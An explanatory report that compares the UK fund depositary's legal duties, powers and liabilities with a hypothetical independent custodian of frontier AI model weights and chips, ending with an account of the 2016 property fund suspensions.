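# Could a fund-style depositary hold frontier AI model weights and compute?

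## What a depositary is and what a custodian of AI models and chips would do

A depositary is a firm that holds an investment fund's assets and oversees parts of the work of the firm that runs the fund. In the United Kingdom, every open-ended investment company (OEIC) must appoint one, so the people who choose its investments never hold them. An OEIC is a fund set up as a company to invest its shareholders' pooled money. It issues new shares when investors put money in and redeems them when investors want their money back.

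Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have no such division. They generally keep their own models and decide when to run, release or change them. Some researchers would like an outside body to hold the models, the chips that run them, or at least the keys. Whether a body built like a fund depositary could do that job depends on what a depositary does day to day, which is easiest to see by tracing money through a fund.

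### One investor's £1,000

Suppose an investor sends £1,000 to an OEIC that owns shares in British companies. The money goes first to the authorised corporate director (ACD), the firm legally responsible for running the fund. According to *Authorised Funds* (2017), a guide from the Investment Association, the fund managers' trade body, the ACD is in practice the OEIC's only director. The ACD may delegate the choice of investments to a separate investment manager, whose brand is often the one investors recognise (Ellison, *ACD Governance*, 2022). The ACD remains responsible for what the investment manager does, whether the two firms belong to the same group or are linked only by a contract.

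The ACD values everything the fund owns, which the rules call the scheme property, and works out a price per share. If the next valuation gives a price of £2, an investor who puts in £1,000 gets 500 shares, before charges. Under the Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA's) *COLL 6 Operating duties and responsibilities*, a chapter of its rulebook for these funds, the ACD must pay for new shares by the close of the fourth business day after the fund issues them.

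Under the usual British practice, investors buy shares from the fund's authorised corporate director (ACD), not from the fund. The ACD keeps a float of shares, known as its box, and trades with investors on its own account, so for a few days the investor depends on the ACD staying solvent. Since 30 April 2026, when the FCA published *Progressing fund tokenisation*, funds have had clearer rules for an optional alternative in which investors deal with the fund directly. In *FCA measures to support Direct 2 Fund dealing and fund tokenisation*, the law firm Travers Smith lists the end of investors' credit risk to the ACD among the benefits.

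Much of the protection a depositary gives investors comes from routine checks. It has to reconcile the fund's cash flows, make sure that investors' subscriptions reach the fund, and check that two sets of records agree on how many shares exist, as the FCA explained when it consulted on direct dealing.

The investment manager decides to spend the £1,000, along with other people's money, on shares in a supermarket chain. The depositary completes the purchase and has the shares registered in its own name or that of a nominee, a company that appears on the register on someone else's behalf. The depositary often appoints a custodian, typically a bank, to hold the shares. The custodian has no duty to check whether the supermarket was a permitted investment. When the supermarket pays a dividend, the depositary collects it for the fund.

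A year later the price has risen to £2.20 and the investor wants to sell. The ACD must ordinarily redeem the 500 shares on request on any dealing day, and it has four business days from the valuation to pay the £1,100, provided the paperwork is in order. It can keep the shares in its box for the next buyer. If it cancels them instead, it calls on the depositary to pay from the scheme property. If the fund is short of cash, the deadline for that payment moves back until the ACD has fixed the shortage. A fund of office blocks cannot sell assets the same day, as a fund of large listed companies usually can.

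An auditor and the FCA also oversee the fund, though less closely. The ACD appoints the auditor, who reports each year on whether the accounts give a true and fair view. The FCA authorises the fund, the ACD and the depositary, and can fine either firm or order it to compensate the fund.

An ACD that held the fund's assets itself could lend them to a struggling sister company, sell them to cover its own debts, or report holdings that did not exist. If it failed, even without wrongdoing, its creditors might claim any assets held in its name. The FCA's *Registration of authorised fund assets* (2026) gives the purpose of an independent depositary as protecting investors' interests and reducing the risk that assets are lost or misappropriated. When a separate depositary holds the assets, the ACD can go bust without affecting them.

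The OEIC does not hold its own assets, although it is a company and can own things, because the ACD is usually its sole director and would then control them. The arrangement is meant to prevent that. The ACD also may not delegate investment management to the depositary, so the depositary offers no protection against bad judgement. If the supermarket shares halve in value and the purchase was within the rules, the investor bears the loss.

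### Model weights and compute

An AI custodian would hold two different things, model weights and chips. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires during training and that determine how it behaves. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) compares them to dials that developers can adjust to shape the output. The largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. The weights are stored in computer files, and anyone with a copy and enough suitable hardware can run the model.

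Who holds the weights now depends on the developer's policy. Providers of closed models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, typically keep the weights private, control how customers reach the model and choose when to update it. *Responsibility follows control* describes how open weights divide these roles among several organisations. One trains and releases the model, a repository such as Hugging Face distributes it, another team may retrain it, and a fourth builds a product on it. A custodian could hold a copy of a model already released this way but would have no control over it, so the question of custody mainly concerns closed weights.

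The second thing is compute, meaning the specialised chips (accelerators) and the data centres that house them. Compute is physical, scarce and concentrated. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) puts about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity under United States control, 15% under China's and 5% under the European Union's.

Model weights and chips are not much use without each other. Moonshot, a Chinese developer that publishes its weights, recommends running its Kimi K3 model on linked groups of 64 or more accelerators. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) concludes from this that having the weights is necessary but not sufficient for anyone who wants a fallback model. Most users will reach a model of that size through a specialised cloud provider, even when its weights are public. A custodian of weights would therefore be unable to run the model until someone supplied the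 chips. A custodian of chips would have power over every model running on them, but not over copies running elsewhere.

### Why anyone would want an independent holder

Preventing theft is the reason for custody with the most support among security specialists. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research to rank the field's ten most important areas. Hardware that protects weights while a model runs came fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights came eighth. The paper also warns that the few private companies developing these systems face threats from nation states that no single company can handle. (Several of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells AI security services, a conflict of interest the paper discloses.) These findings support better security, but only indirectly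 support having a separate institution hold the weights. A developer that serves a model to customers needs a working copy, so a second copy held by a custodian gives thieves a second target. Custody reduces the risk of theft only if it reduces the number of places where usable weights exist, or secures them better than the developer would.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests confining a model's weights to a handful of data centres and securing them against outsiders and the developer's own staff, in a way that another party can verify. It also warns that protection against the most capable states could take many years to build.

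Insolvency is the reason for using a custodian that is closest to the case for fund depositaries. If the ACD collapses, the investor's supermarket shares are protected because the ACD never owned them. A developer, however, normally owns its weights, so if it failed, whoever wound it up would presumably try to sell them to the highest bidder, who might have poor security or bad intentions. An independent holder could refuse to hand the weights to an unsuitable buyer, but only if its rights were enforceable against the developer's creditors.

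The remaining reasons are to prevent unauthorised use and to provide a stop that the developer cannot override. An employee might run a model outside its permitted environment, or the company might deploy one before anyone outside had agreed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes model locking, in which chips would encrypt the weights during training and a central or multilateral body would control the decryption keys. Researchers could still train and test the model, but nobody could deploy it or pass it on until that body issued a key. Because the lock restricts release but not training, the proposal pairs it with other measures, such as caps on training computation.

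### Six elements of the depositary's job

The word "depositary" covers several functions that need not go together, and an AI custodian might have some without the others.

| Element | In an OEIC | For weights or compute |
|---|---|---|
| Title | The depositary or its nominee is the registered owner | The custodian owns the legal rights in the weights, or owns the chips |
| Safekeeping | It protects assets and ownership documents from loss | It guards the files, the decryption keys or the data centre |
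| Oversight | It takes reasonable care that the ACD follows rules on dealing, pricing and investment limits | It checks that the developer trains and deploys within agreed limits |
| Power to stop or reverse | It can require the ACD to cancel a deal that breaks the rules | It withholds a key or cuts off the chips |
| Reporting to a regulator | It tells the FCA of significant problems it comes across | It tells a public authority of breaches |
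| Independence backed by liability | It is a separate firm that may have to pay for its failures | It is a separate firm with money at stake |

Other existing roles have only some of these functions. A nominee holds title and does little else. A custodian bank keeps assets safe but does not oversee the ACD. An auditor inspects the accounts and holds no assets. The depositary is unusual in having all of these functions, and they support one another. For example, it can see what the ACD is doing partly because it handles the transactions.

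The fourth element looks weaker for AI. If a fund buys something it should not have, the depositary can make the ACD sell it and cover the loss, which leaves investors roughly where they started. An AI custodian could not undo a leak of model weights, so its power would lie almost entirely in prevention.

No published proposal appears to apply the OEIC depositary to AI, but some related work includes parts of it. Model locking provides a power to stop. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a small trial that also provided one, in which the UK's AI Safety Institute tested an Anthropic model on questions about biology. The model and the questions were placed in a secure enclave, a sealed-off area of a computer that kept each side's secrets from the other, and either party could approve or deny the computations. The evaluation took under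 two hours to run, and the veto Anthropic gave the institute covered only that evaluation, not the model as a whole.

Two proposals on the forum LessWrong for safekeeping models differ on whether a third party should have a copy. *Safety cases we can check together* favours escrow, in which the developer deposits a file identical to the model it deployed. The file is released on a schedule fixed in advance, so that others can later check what the developer claimed about safety. *Proof of retention* favours something like a public notary or a register of deeds. The developer keeps the file and periodically publishes a short mathematical proof that it still matches a fingerprint the developer registered when it archived the file. This has the advantage over escrow of creating no new copies. However, the proof can't show that the registered file was the real model and not a string of zeros,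 so the proposal relies on an outside auditor to check that.

A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2026) outlines a paper on "AI-gatekeepers", outside parties who audit or certify AI systems. The paper finds that the laws it surveys rarely require audits. It opposes strict liability for gatekeepers, meaning liability without proof of fault, and instead favours transparency about audits and rules on governance. An AI depositary modelled on a fund depositary need not conflict with that view, because a fund depositary must carry out its oversight with reasonable care.

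### Whom the custodian would serve

The basic flaw in the comparison is that a fund depositary protects investors who own the value of the assets, whereas an AI custodian would mainly protect outsiders who have no ownership stake in the model.

COLL requires the depositary to act solely in the interests of the fund's investors. Investors leaving the fund want a high price and those joining want a low one, but all of them want the fund's assets kept safe. The owners of an AI developer would likewise welcome a custodian that prevented theft. They would not welcome one that kept a finished and profitable model off the market because it might help someone attack a hospital's computers. Most of the patients protected by that decision would never know about it, and they would have no shares in the developer and no contract with the custodian.

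This affects how anyone would hold the custodian to its job. When a fund depositary fails, money is missing from an identifiable fund, and the FCA can order the depositary to pay it back. If an AI custodian released a model it should have withheld, the harm might fall on millions of strangers, few of whom could trace it to that decision. Letting a developer choose its own custodian would also be awkward. In an OEIC, the ACD appoints the depositary that will oversee it, but this is tolerable because the law then fixes whose interests the depositary must serve. Without such a law, the developer would only be hiring a contractor. Ownership of the assets would not create a duty to outsiders, so that duty would have to come from a statute or a licence that a public authority could enforce.

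## The OEIC depositary in law: title, safekeeping, oversight and powers

*The Open-Ended Investment Companies Regulations 2001*, which the Treasury made under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, set the basic requirements for a fund's depositary, including who may take on the role. COLL, the FCA's rulebook for authorised funds, contains most of the depositary's day-to-day duties.

Some of those duties vary with the type of fund. Many retail OEICs are UCITS (undertakings for collective investment in transferable securities), a category from European law for funds that hold mainly shares, bonds and other financial assets. Any other fund, including one that owns office blocks, is an alternative investment fund (AIF). Britain kept the European rules for both types when it left the EU, but they may soon change. Sanders (2026), in *FCA and Treasury publish landmark consultation on AIFMD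 rules*, reported in July that the FCA and the Treasury were consulting on more proportionate replacements for the AIF rules. The basic requirement to safekeep an authorised fund's assets seems less likely to change, because it comes from legislation that the FCA cannot change alone.

### Whose name is on the register

Regulation 5 requires an OEIC to entrust all its scheme property to a depositary for safekeeping. A depositary could look after property without being its legal owner, but Rule 6.6.12R, in the FCA's *COLL 6.6 Powers and duties of the scheme, the authorised fund manager*, requires anything that has a register of owners, such as shares or land, to be registered in the name of the depositary or its nominee as soon as practicable after the purchase. The depositary must also take control of any title documents and make sure that it receives any payout from derivatives.

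Cash is different because nobody keeps a register of who owns it. According to *FCA sets approach for direct dealing and tokenisation for UK fund management*, the law firm Linklaters' summary of the 2026 direct dealing rules, the FCA treats the money in a fund's new dealing account as scheme property but not as property in registered form. A UCITS may keep cash in a bank account in the name of the fund, the depositary or the ACD acting for the fund.

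The FCA could let an OEIC put its own name on the register, because regulation 5 allows it to exempt particular kinds of property from the safekeeping requirement. It has exempted only tangible movable property, and said in its 2026 consultation on registering fund assets that a wider exemption would undermine investor protection. The Regulations also let the depositary pass assets to a "third party", but in the FCA's view that term excludes the OEIC and its ACD, so the depositary cannot hand the assets back to them. The FCA accepts that this area of law can be interpreted differently, but says its reading matches the long-standing position in its fund rules.

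Although the depositary is the registered owner, the value belongs to the fund. A UCITS depositary must record the fund's securities in segregated accounts, so that anyone checking can always tell they belong to the fund. It may lend, pledge or sell them only on the ACD's instructions for the fund or where the stock-lending rules allow it.

The ACD's insolvency is unlikely even to delay access to the assets, according to the FCA, because none of them are in the ACD's name. The shares may well be in the name of the depositary or its nominee, however. If the depositary failed, the fund would have to rely on the segregated records to show that the shares were never part of the depositary's own assets. The FCA's client-asset rules aim to preserve the fund's ownership if the depositary fails, but this protection depends on properly kept records. Anyone copying this arrangement for AI would need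 some equivalent proof of ownership, and there is no public register of who owns a set of model weights.

Many OEICs are umbrellas, single companies containing several sub-funds, each with its own pool of assets. Under Regulation 11A, each sub-fund's assets belong exclusively to it, and any contract to the contrary is void. If a sub-fund of technology shares could not pay its debts, its creditors could not claim against a bond sub-fund in the same company. A foreign court might not apply a British statute, so an ACD with reason to suspect that a foreign-law contract conflicts with this principle must investigate, then take steps such as renegotiating or exiting the contract. An AI developer and its custodian could not get this kind of protection from a contract alone, because the developer's other creditors would not have agreed to it.

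### Shares at the end of a chain

Most of the shares in a modern fund are held electronically, not on paper. If an OEIC buys shares in a Japanese carmaker, its depositary may use a global custodian bank, which in turn uses a local bank in Tokyo. The local bank has an account at Japan's central securities depository, which keeps the electronic records. Each firm's holding is recorded in the books of the next firm in the chain. The official record may name the last firm or its nominee, and the British depositary's name may not appear in any records in Japan.

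Read literally, rule 6.6.12R seems to forbid this, but the FCA considers the rule consistent with modern custody chains for electronic securities. The FCA is stricter about buildings. Unless the rules permit delegation, a building must be on the land register in the name of the depositary or a nominee it controls.

The FCA's *COLL 6.6B UCITS depositaries* sets conditions for delegating the safekeeping of securities. The depositary needs an objective reason for delegating and must take due care in choosing and monitoring the delegate. The delegate must ordinarily be under effective prudential regulation, including minimum capital requirements, and an outside auditor must periodically confirm that it still holds the securities. The delegate must keep them separate from its own assets and do everything necessary to keep them out of its creditors' reach. It may pool the securities of several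 UCITS in one account, provided that the account contains none of its own. If it delegates safekeeping to another firm, equivalent conditions apply to that firm.

If a country's law requires a local custodian and no local firm meets the regulatory standard, the depositary may still use a local firm, as long as the ACD consents and investors learn of the reasons and the risks before they invest.

A UCITS depositary can delegate safekeeping of the assets, but not its oversight of the ACD or its monitoring of cash. An AI custodian might divide its work the same way, renting space in a secure data centre while doing its own checks on the developer.

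### When assets go missing

If a bank somewhere down the chain loses the fund's supermarket shares through fraud, the rules inherited from Europe normally require the depositary to return identical securities, or their value, without undue delay. The depositary avoids liability only if it can show that the loss came from an external event beyond its reasonable control, and that it could not have avoided the consequences despite every reasonable effort. Lawyers call this strict liability, because having been careful is not enough of a defence. It covers the loss of the shares themselves, not a fall in their price.

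Strict liability covers only what the rules call custodial assets. The FCA sorts a fund's possible investments into three categories, with different consequences if something goes wrong.

| Type of asset | Legal category | The depositary's liability |
|---|---|---|
| Transferable shares and bonds, money market instruments, and units in other funds that fit in a financial instruments account | Custodial assets | Strict |
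| Securities that holders cannot transfer, and some interests in partnerships that count as funds | Safe custody investments, but not custodial assets | For breaking the rules, negligence or breach of contract |
| Buildings, land, and interests in partnerships that do not count as funds | Neither | For breaking the rules, negligence or breach of contract |

The FCA is slightly tentative about the lower two rows, saying that strict liability is "unlikely to apply". It does not apply at all under the AIF rules when the fund's manager is small enough to fall below their size threshold. Some of these smaller funds also give the depositary more freedom to delegate. In a retail AIF with a small manager, it can let an outside firm hold title to a building, and COLL will not hold it responsible for that firm's mistakes if it can show that the delegation was reasonable, the firm was competent and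 it took reasonable care over the firm's work. If it picks an associate of the manager instead, it remains as liable as if it had done the job itself. (In 2026 the FCA proposed letting managers' affiliates hold title to buildings in larger funds as well.)

The distinction makes some practical sense. A depositary that loses 10,000 shares in a listed company can buy 10,000 identical ones, so it can estimate the cost in advance and insure against it, but it cannot buy an identical office block. AI chips can be replaced in the same way as shares, at least while the manufacturer still sells that model. If weights are stolen, the developer probably still has its own copy but has lost their secrecy. Strict liability for weights would therefore need another way to measure the damage, and the custodian might be unable to pay the amount.

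### Reasonable care over a short list

Rule 6.6.4R sets out the depositary's general duty of oversight. The duty covers the rules on investment limits, dealing, pricing, borrowing, valuing the assets, and accounting for and distributing income. It extends to any provisions on these subjects in the fund's constitution or prospectus. The depositary must also take continuing care that the ACD has suitable pricing procedures and keeps enough records to show that it follows them.

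Under the "reasonable care" standard, the fund can break a rule without the depositary also breaking one. If an ACD forges documents well enough to fool a depositary that made all the sensible checks, the ACD has broken the rules but the depositary probably hasn't. If the depositary never looked at the documents, it has broken the rules too.

The rule on dilution shows how carefully the FCA has kept investment judgement off the list. When many investors leave a fund at once, the fund has to sell assets, and the dealing costs fall on the investors who stay. The ACD can shift those costs to the investors who are leaving by adjusting the price or charging a levy. Under the FCA rules, the depositary must take reasonable care to see that the ACD considers using this power, takes account of everything relevant and stays within the restrictions on it. But the depositary has no duty over what the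 ACD then decides, and a decision made properly can still be a bad one.

A UCITS depositary has further duties with stricter wording. It must "ensure" that dealing and pricing comply with the law and the fund's documents, that money due to the fund from its transactions arrives within the usual time, and that the ACD applies the fund's income correctly. These duties are not qualified by the words "reasonable care". It is unclear how much difference the stricter wording makes, because the depositary's prescribed method is largely to check things after they have happened.

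When it takes on a UCITS, the depositary must assess the risks in the fund's strategy and the ACD's organisation, then design its checks accordingly. A fund that invests in large British companies and has an experienced manager might need fewer checks than one that trades derivatives through several outside firms. The ACD must give the depositary the information it needs and let it inspect the ACD's books and visit its premises. The ACD must also ensure that the depositary receives every instruction about the fund's assets, so that the depositary can do its own reconciliation rather than rely on the ACD's.

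The depositary must also have a clear escalation procedure for possible discrepancies and show it to the FCA on request. The law does not specify the steps, but a plausible procedure would start with a question to the ACD's operations staff, then go to its head of compliance and then its board, with a deadline at each stage and a report to the FCA if the problem remained. Since 2020, depositaries of funds that invest mainly in hard-to-sell assets have had to oversee liquidity in a similar way.

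Much of this oversight is arithmetic. Two competent people with the same records should agree on whether a holding exceeds 10% of the fund. An AI custodian could similarly check compliance with a cap on training computation or a list of approved data centres. If it had to decide whether a model was safe enough to release, it would be making the kind of judgement that a fund depositary leaves to the ACD.

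### What the depositary can make the manager do

The ACD must immediately supply any information about running the fund that the depositary reasonably requires. Under Schedule 1 to the OEIC Regulations, the depositary can also demand explanations from the company's officers and see the papers for board meetings, except those about its own appointment or removal. It can call a general meeting of shareholders whenever it sees fit and speak there on matters that concern it as depositary.

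The depositary's strongest ordinary power, under rule 6.6.10R(3), is to have a forbidden deal cancelled, or the previous situation restored, at the ACD's cost. If the ACD breaks an investment limit and the breach was within its control, rule 6.6.14R requires the depositary, as soon as it learns of the breach, to make sure that the ACD puts things right at the ACD's own expense.

The depositary is involved earlier when the asset is a building, because the ACD needs its consent before buying or selling one. The depositary can also have a deal cancelled if someone else would have to keep the title documents and the depositary could not reasonably be expected to accept responsibility for that.

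In an emergency, the depositary can stop investors from entering or leaving the fund. Under the FCA's *COLL 7.2 Suspension and restart of dealings*, the ACD must suspend dealings without delay if the depositary requires it, where exceptional circumstances make this in the interest of all the investors. The ACD can also suspend dealings itself, with the depositary's prior agreement. The two firms must formally review any suspension at least every 28 days and tell the FCA the result. Under the guidance, trouble selling assets may not justify a suspension alone, except in funds that specialise in illiquid assets.

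Suspension stops dealings in the fund's own shares, but the investment manager can carry on buying and selling investments. The depositary has no general power to order a manager to stop work. A custodian that could switch off a developer's AI model would therefore have considerably more power than a fund depositary has.

The depositary also has limited power to dismiss the ACD. The FCA's *COLL 6.5 Appointment and replacement of the authorised fund manager* allows it to end the appointment of an ACD that is the sole director, but only after certain events, nearly all of them signs of insolvency, such as a winding-up petition or the appointment of a receiver. Incompetence and repeated rule-breaking are not among these events. In an authorised unit trust, a similar fund set up as a trust, the depositary can remove the manager by stating in writing its reasonable opinion that a change would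 be in investors' interests. The difference may arise because an OEIC is a company, whose shareholders can vote on directors at meetings.

If an OEIC loses its last director, the depositary must appoint a new ACD. Until then, it may hire an authorised firm to choose the investments or, if no other rule forbids it, manage the assets itself. According to RBS International, which is in the same banking group as the depositary NatWest Trustee and Depositary Services, a 14-month FCA review of how depositaries would replace a manager identified insolvency as the most likely reason for doing so. Several depositaries, including NatWest's, then wrote "playbooks" setting out who would do what, how quickly, and what would trigger the plan. A custodian of AI models would need a similar plan if it might have to keep a model running for customers after the developer collapsed.

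For most other serious problems, the depositary must report to the FCA and leave the remedy to it. The FCA can direct an OEIC to stop issuing or redeeming shares, or to wind itself up. It can also ask a court to replace the ACD, the depositary or both with firms it nominates. The depositary can petition a court to wind up the OEIC, but it must send the FCA a copy of the petition, and the FCA has a right to be heard.

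Despite these powers, the depositary must generally do as the ACD says. It may be the registered owner of the supermarket shares, but under rule 6.6.13R it votes them as the ACD instructs. The main exception is for holdings in other funds run by the same manager. The ACD would be voting on its own conduct there, so the depositary votes as it reasonably believes the investors' interests require. A UCITS depositary must also carry out the ACD's other instructions, even to buy an investment it thinks is bad, unless they conflict with the law, the fund's documents or the investment limits.

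### An over-limit purchase, from order to reversal

Suppose a UCITS has £200 million of assets, including 6 million shares in a supermarket at £3 each. That holding is worth £18 million, or 9% of the fund, and the fund may hold at most 10% of its assets in one company's shares.

On Monday, the investment manager orders another 2 million shares for £6 million, which would bring the holding to £24 million. The manager's software approves the order because it is using last month's fund value of £240 million, which would make the holding exactly 10% of the fund. Investors have since withdrawn £40 million, so the holding would actually be 12%.

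The broker carries out the order, and the fund has to honour it. Under regulations 39 and 40, someone who deals with an OEIC in good faith need not ask whether the deal is within the fund's limits. The broker would lose this protection if it knew that the purchase broke the rules, or deliberately avoided finding out, but nothing suggests that here. The depositary could in principle refuse to settle the purchase, since its duty to follow instructions does not cover those that break the investment limits. Refusing would leave the fund in default on a binding contract. In any case, the depositary does most of its checking afterwards. It settles the trade on Wednesday and holds the new shares in custody with the old ones.

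On Thursday, the depositary notices the 12% holding in a routine check and asks the ACD for an explanation. The ACD discovers the out-of-date valuation. The investment manager made the mistake, but the ACD must correct it immediately at its own expense.

The share price has meanwhile fallen to £2.85. The depositary requires the ACD to sell 2 million shares, which brings in £5.7 million. The fund paid £6 million for them, plus £30,000 in stamp duty and, say, £10,000 in dealing costs, so the ACD pays the fund the £340,000 difference. A smaller sale would have brought the holding back under 10%, and the depositary might have accepted one, but reversing the whole purchase comes closest to restoring the previous situation.

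Investors have also lost £900,000 on the 6 million shares that the fund already owned. Nobody compensates them for that, because the original holding was within the rules. If the price had risen instead, the fund would have kept the profit on the extra shares.

The depositary still has to decide whether to tell the FCA. A single error that the ACD fixed within the week might not be significant enough to report, but if the software had been using old valuations for a year, that almost certainly would be.

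The outcome would be different if nobody had bought anything. Say a takeover bid pushed the supermarket's share price up by 30%. The original holding would grow to £23.4 million in a fund now worth £205.4 million, or about 11.4%. The fund would be over its limit through no fault of the ACD, which would then have up to six months to bring the holding down, with regard to investors' interests, and would not have to bear the cost. (For buildings the limit is two years, because they take longer to sell.)

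If the ACD refused to reverse Monday's purchase, the depositary could not sell the shares on its own authority, even though they were in its name. The rules provide for it to require the ACD to act. The depositary would have to follow its escalation procedure and report the refusal to the FCA, and an ACD that kept refusing would risk losing its authorisation. The threat of regulatory action is probably a large part of why ACDs comply.

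### Who chooses the depositary and who pays it

The depositary must be a company incorporated in the United Kingdom, have FCA permission for the role, and be independent of both the OEIC and its directors. The OEIC Regulations do not define "independent". The FCA's rules on conflicts of interest partly address what independence requires, and they are more permissive than the ordinary meaning of the word.

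A UCITS depositary may do other business that could create a conflict of interest, as long as it identifies the conflict, separates the relevant staff and reporting lines, manages the risk and discloses it to investors. The depositary can belong to a bank that holds the fund's cash on deposit, if the terms are at least as good as the fund could get from an unconnected bank. When the ACD, the depositary or one of their associates sells an asset to the fund, the price needs outside evidence, such as a trade on an exchange or an independent valuation. If an ACD exceeds its powers in a deal between the fund and itself, the fund can usually cancel the deal, and the ACD must hand over any profit.

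The application to set up an OEIC names the first depositary. As the usual sole director, the ACD chooses any later one, but it must notify the FCA of the proposed replacement and wait until the FCA approves or a month passes without a formal warning that the FCA intends to refuse.

A depositary may not resign until a successor is in place, and it must make sure that the successor knows about anything it has reported to the FCA. When it leaves, it can write a statement about the circumstances of its departure. The company then has 14 days either to send the statement to shareholders or to go to court, and the court can block the statement only if the depositary is using it to secure needless publicity for something defamatory. This makes it harder for an ACD to quietly remove a depositary that has been difficult. A contractor that an AI company dropped would not normally have a right to address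 the company's shareholders, and might well have signed a confidentiality agreement.

The depositary's fee normally comes out of the scheme property, so the investors pay it, but the ACD negotiates it. The ACD must also assess each year whether the fund's charges are justified, partly by comparing them with market rates. This guards against overcharging, but it also helps the ACD justify choosing a cheap depositary, which may have fewer people to carry out checks.

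### Who can sue

If a depositary breaks the FCA's rules, the FCA says that a "private person" (broadly, an individual investor and not a business) may be able to sue for any resulting loss. The ACD may also be able to sue on the fund's behalf for negligence or breach of contract. Eligible investors can also complain to the depositary and, if they are unhappy with its answer, take the complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

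The second of these routes is weak where the depositary failed to notice that the ACD was breaking the rules, because that same ACD would ordinarily bring the fund's claim. It has little reason to start a lawsuit that would expose its own conduct to scrutiny. A new ACD or a liquidator would have less reason to avoid that scrutiny.

Regulation 62 voids any term, in the fund's constitution or in a contract, that excuses the depositary from liability for failing to exercise due care and diligence, or that makes someone else pay for that failure. The OEIC may buy insurance for the depositary if the fund is a UCITS, while separate rules govern AIFs. An AI developer and its custodian would have strong reasons to agree a low cap on liability, since a serious leak could cost more than the custodian was worth. They could probably write that cap into the contract unless Parliament passed an equivalent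 of regulation 62.

Under regulation 63, a court that finds the depositary failed to exercise due care can still release it from all or part of its liability if it acted honestly and reasonably and ought fairly to be excused. A depositary that expects a claim can ask for this relief before anyone sues.

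## The property fund suspensions of 2016 and 2019

In July 2016, some of Britain's largest property funds stopped letting investors take their money out. One of them, M&G Property Portfolio, suspended withdrawals again in December 2019, for 17 months. The funds had promised to pay investors faster than they could sell buildings. Safekeeping had not failed, since the funds still owned their buildings.

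### Why it pays to leave first

Selling an office block can take months because the seller has to find a buyer, agree a price and complete the legal work. The seller usually has to sell the whole building at once. Yet most property funds let investors redeem every business day. According to the FCA's *Illiquid assets and open-ended investment funds* (2017), 15 of the 19 authorised property funds that the regulator was monitoring closely in 2016 offered daily dealing.

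The rules allowed daily dealing but did not require it. A retail property fund had to offer redemptions at least once a fortnight, or once every six months if its documents provided for limited redemption. Managers had commercial reasons to offer daily dealing anyway. Some online fund platforms required it for listing, and investors and their advisers had come to expect it.

Suppose a fund has 100 million shares priced at £1, £10 million in cash, and nine office blocks that its valuer puts at £10 million each. Bad news then cuts what a buyer would pay for each block to £9 million, but the valuer has not yet lowered the valuations, so the share price is still £1. Investors with 10 million shares redeem them that day and take all the cash. If the price had reflected the news, each share would have been worth 91p. They therefore gained £900,000 at the expense of those who stayed, whose shares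 are now worth 90p and backed entirely by buildings.

The valuer then corrects the figures, and investors with another 10 million shares ask for their money. The fund owes them £9 million and has no cash, so it quickly sells two blocks for £7.2 million each, a fifth less than it could get with more time. After paying these investors, it has seven blocks worth £63 million and £5.4 million in cash, or 85.5p for each remaining share. The first group to leave got £1 a share and the second got 90p, so the remaining investors have a good reason to leave before others do.

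The manager can prevent the first loss by cutting the share price as soon as the news breaks, but a cut based on normal sale values doesn't cover the cost of selling in a hurry. Holding more cash delays the hurried sale, but it lowers returns in ordinary years. The FCA also warned that holding more cash could encourage a run, because investors know the cash will go to whoever leaves first. Suspension stops both losses, but it prevents all investors from withdrawing, including those who need the money.

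### July 2016

Withdrawals from property funds had been rising for about eight months before 23 June 2016, when Britain voted to leave the European Union. The largest funds held between 5% and 15% of their assets in cash going into the referendum. Over eight business days around the end of June, investors withdrew 4.1% of the value of the 15 daily-dealing funds, and about 8% of the value of the worst affected.

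Some valuers warned that their figures had become less reliable. The managers of nine of the 15 funds marked down their buildings by 4% to 15%. IBTimes UK's *UK real estate funds hit as Aviva joins Standard Life* reported cuts of about 5% at Standard Life, Aviva and Aberdeen, and 4% at Henderson.

Standard Life suspended its UK Real Estate Fund at noon on Monday 4 July 2016. The fund had been paying departing investors from cash but could no longer meet all the requests without selling assets (Portfolio Adviser, *SLI suspends UK Real Estate Fund, property shares hit*). Aviva and M&G suspended their funds on Tuesday (portfolio institutional, *SLI, Aviva and M&G suspend property funds amid Brexit uncertainty*, 2016), and Henderson and Columbia Threadneedle suspended theirs on Wednesday (DW, *UK property funds suspend trading*, 2016).

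| Fund | Approximate size | Suspended | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Life Investments UK Real Estate Fund | £2.9 billion | 4 July | Probably an OEIC |
| Aviva Investors Property Trust | £1.8 billion | 5 July | Unit trust |
| M&G Property Portfolio | £4.4 billion | 5 July | OEIC |
| Henderson's UK property fund | €5 billion | 6 July | Probably an OEIC |
| Columbia Threadneedle's UK property fund | £1.4 billion | 6 July | OEIC |

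M&G's and Columbia Threadneedle's funds were property authorised investment funds, a tax status open only to OEICs. Such funds often have a separate feeder fund for investors who cannot conveniently hold the main one, and the feeder may itself be a unit trust, as M&G's appears to have been. Standard Life's fund also had feeders, which suggests that it had the same structure. The difference between OEICs and unit trusts mattered little here, since a depositary has the same powers over suspensions in both. (In a unit trust the depositary is usually called the trustee.)

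Columbia Threadneedle suspended its property fund while it could still pay everyone who had asked to leave. It told the trade paper Professional Adviser that it had so far met withdrawal requests from cash but expected more. Suspending early was probably fairer than waiting for the cash to run out, because the investors who stayed still had a share of the cash as well as the buildings, though it might have infuriated anyone who wanted to sell that week.

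The FCA counted six suspended daily-dealing funds, together worth about £14.6 billion, but did not name them. Press reports named Canada Life as the sixth firm, while Morningstar reported that Aberdeen was restricting withdrawals from its fund. One of the FCA's six was suspended only briefly. Its manager cut the price by 10%, to reflect what it thought the properties would fetch in a quick sale, and let investors cancel their withdrawal requests.

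The other five stayed closed much longer, for between about 12 weeks and just over five months. One reopened at the end of September, three more by the first week of November and the last in mid-December. Once a fund reopened, investors could sell at the current price. Managers had removed their special price cuts at different times, the last after about three months. If the market had recovered by the time a fund reopened, investors who waited might have done better than those who sold in the first days after the vote and took the full cut.

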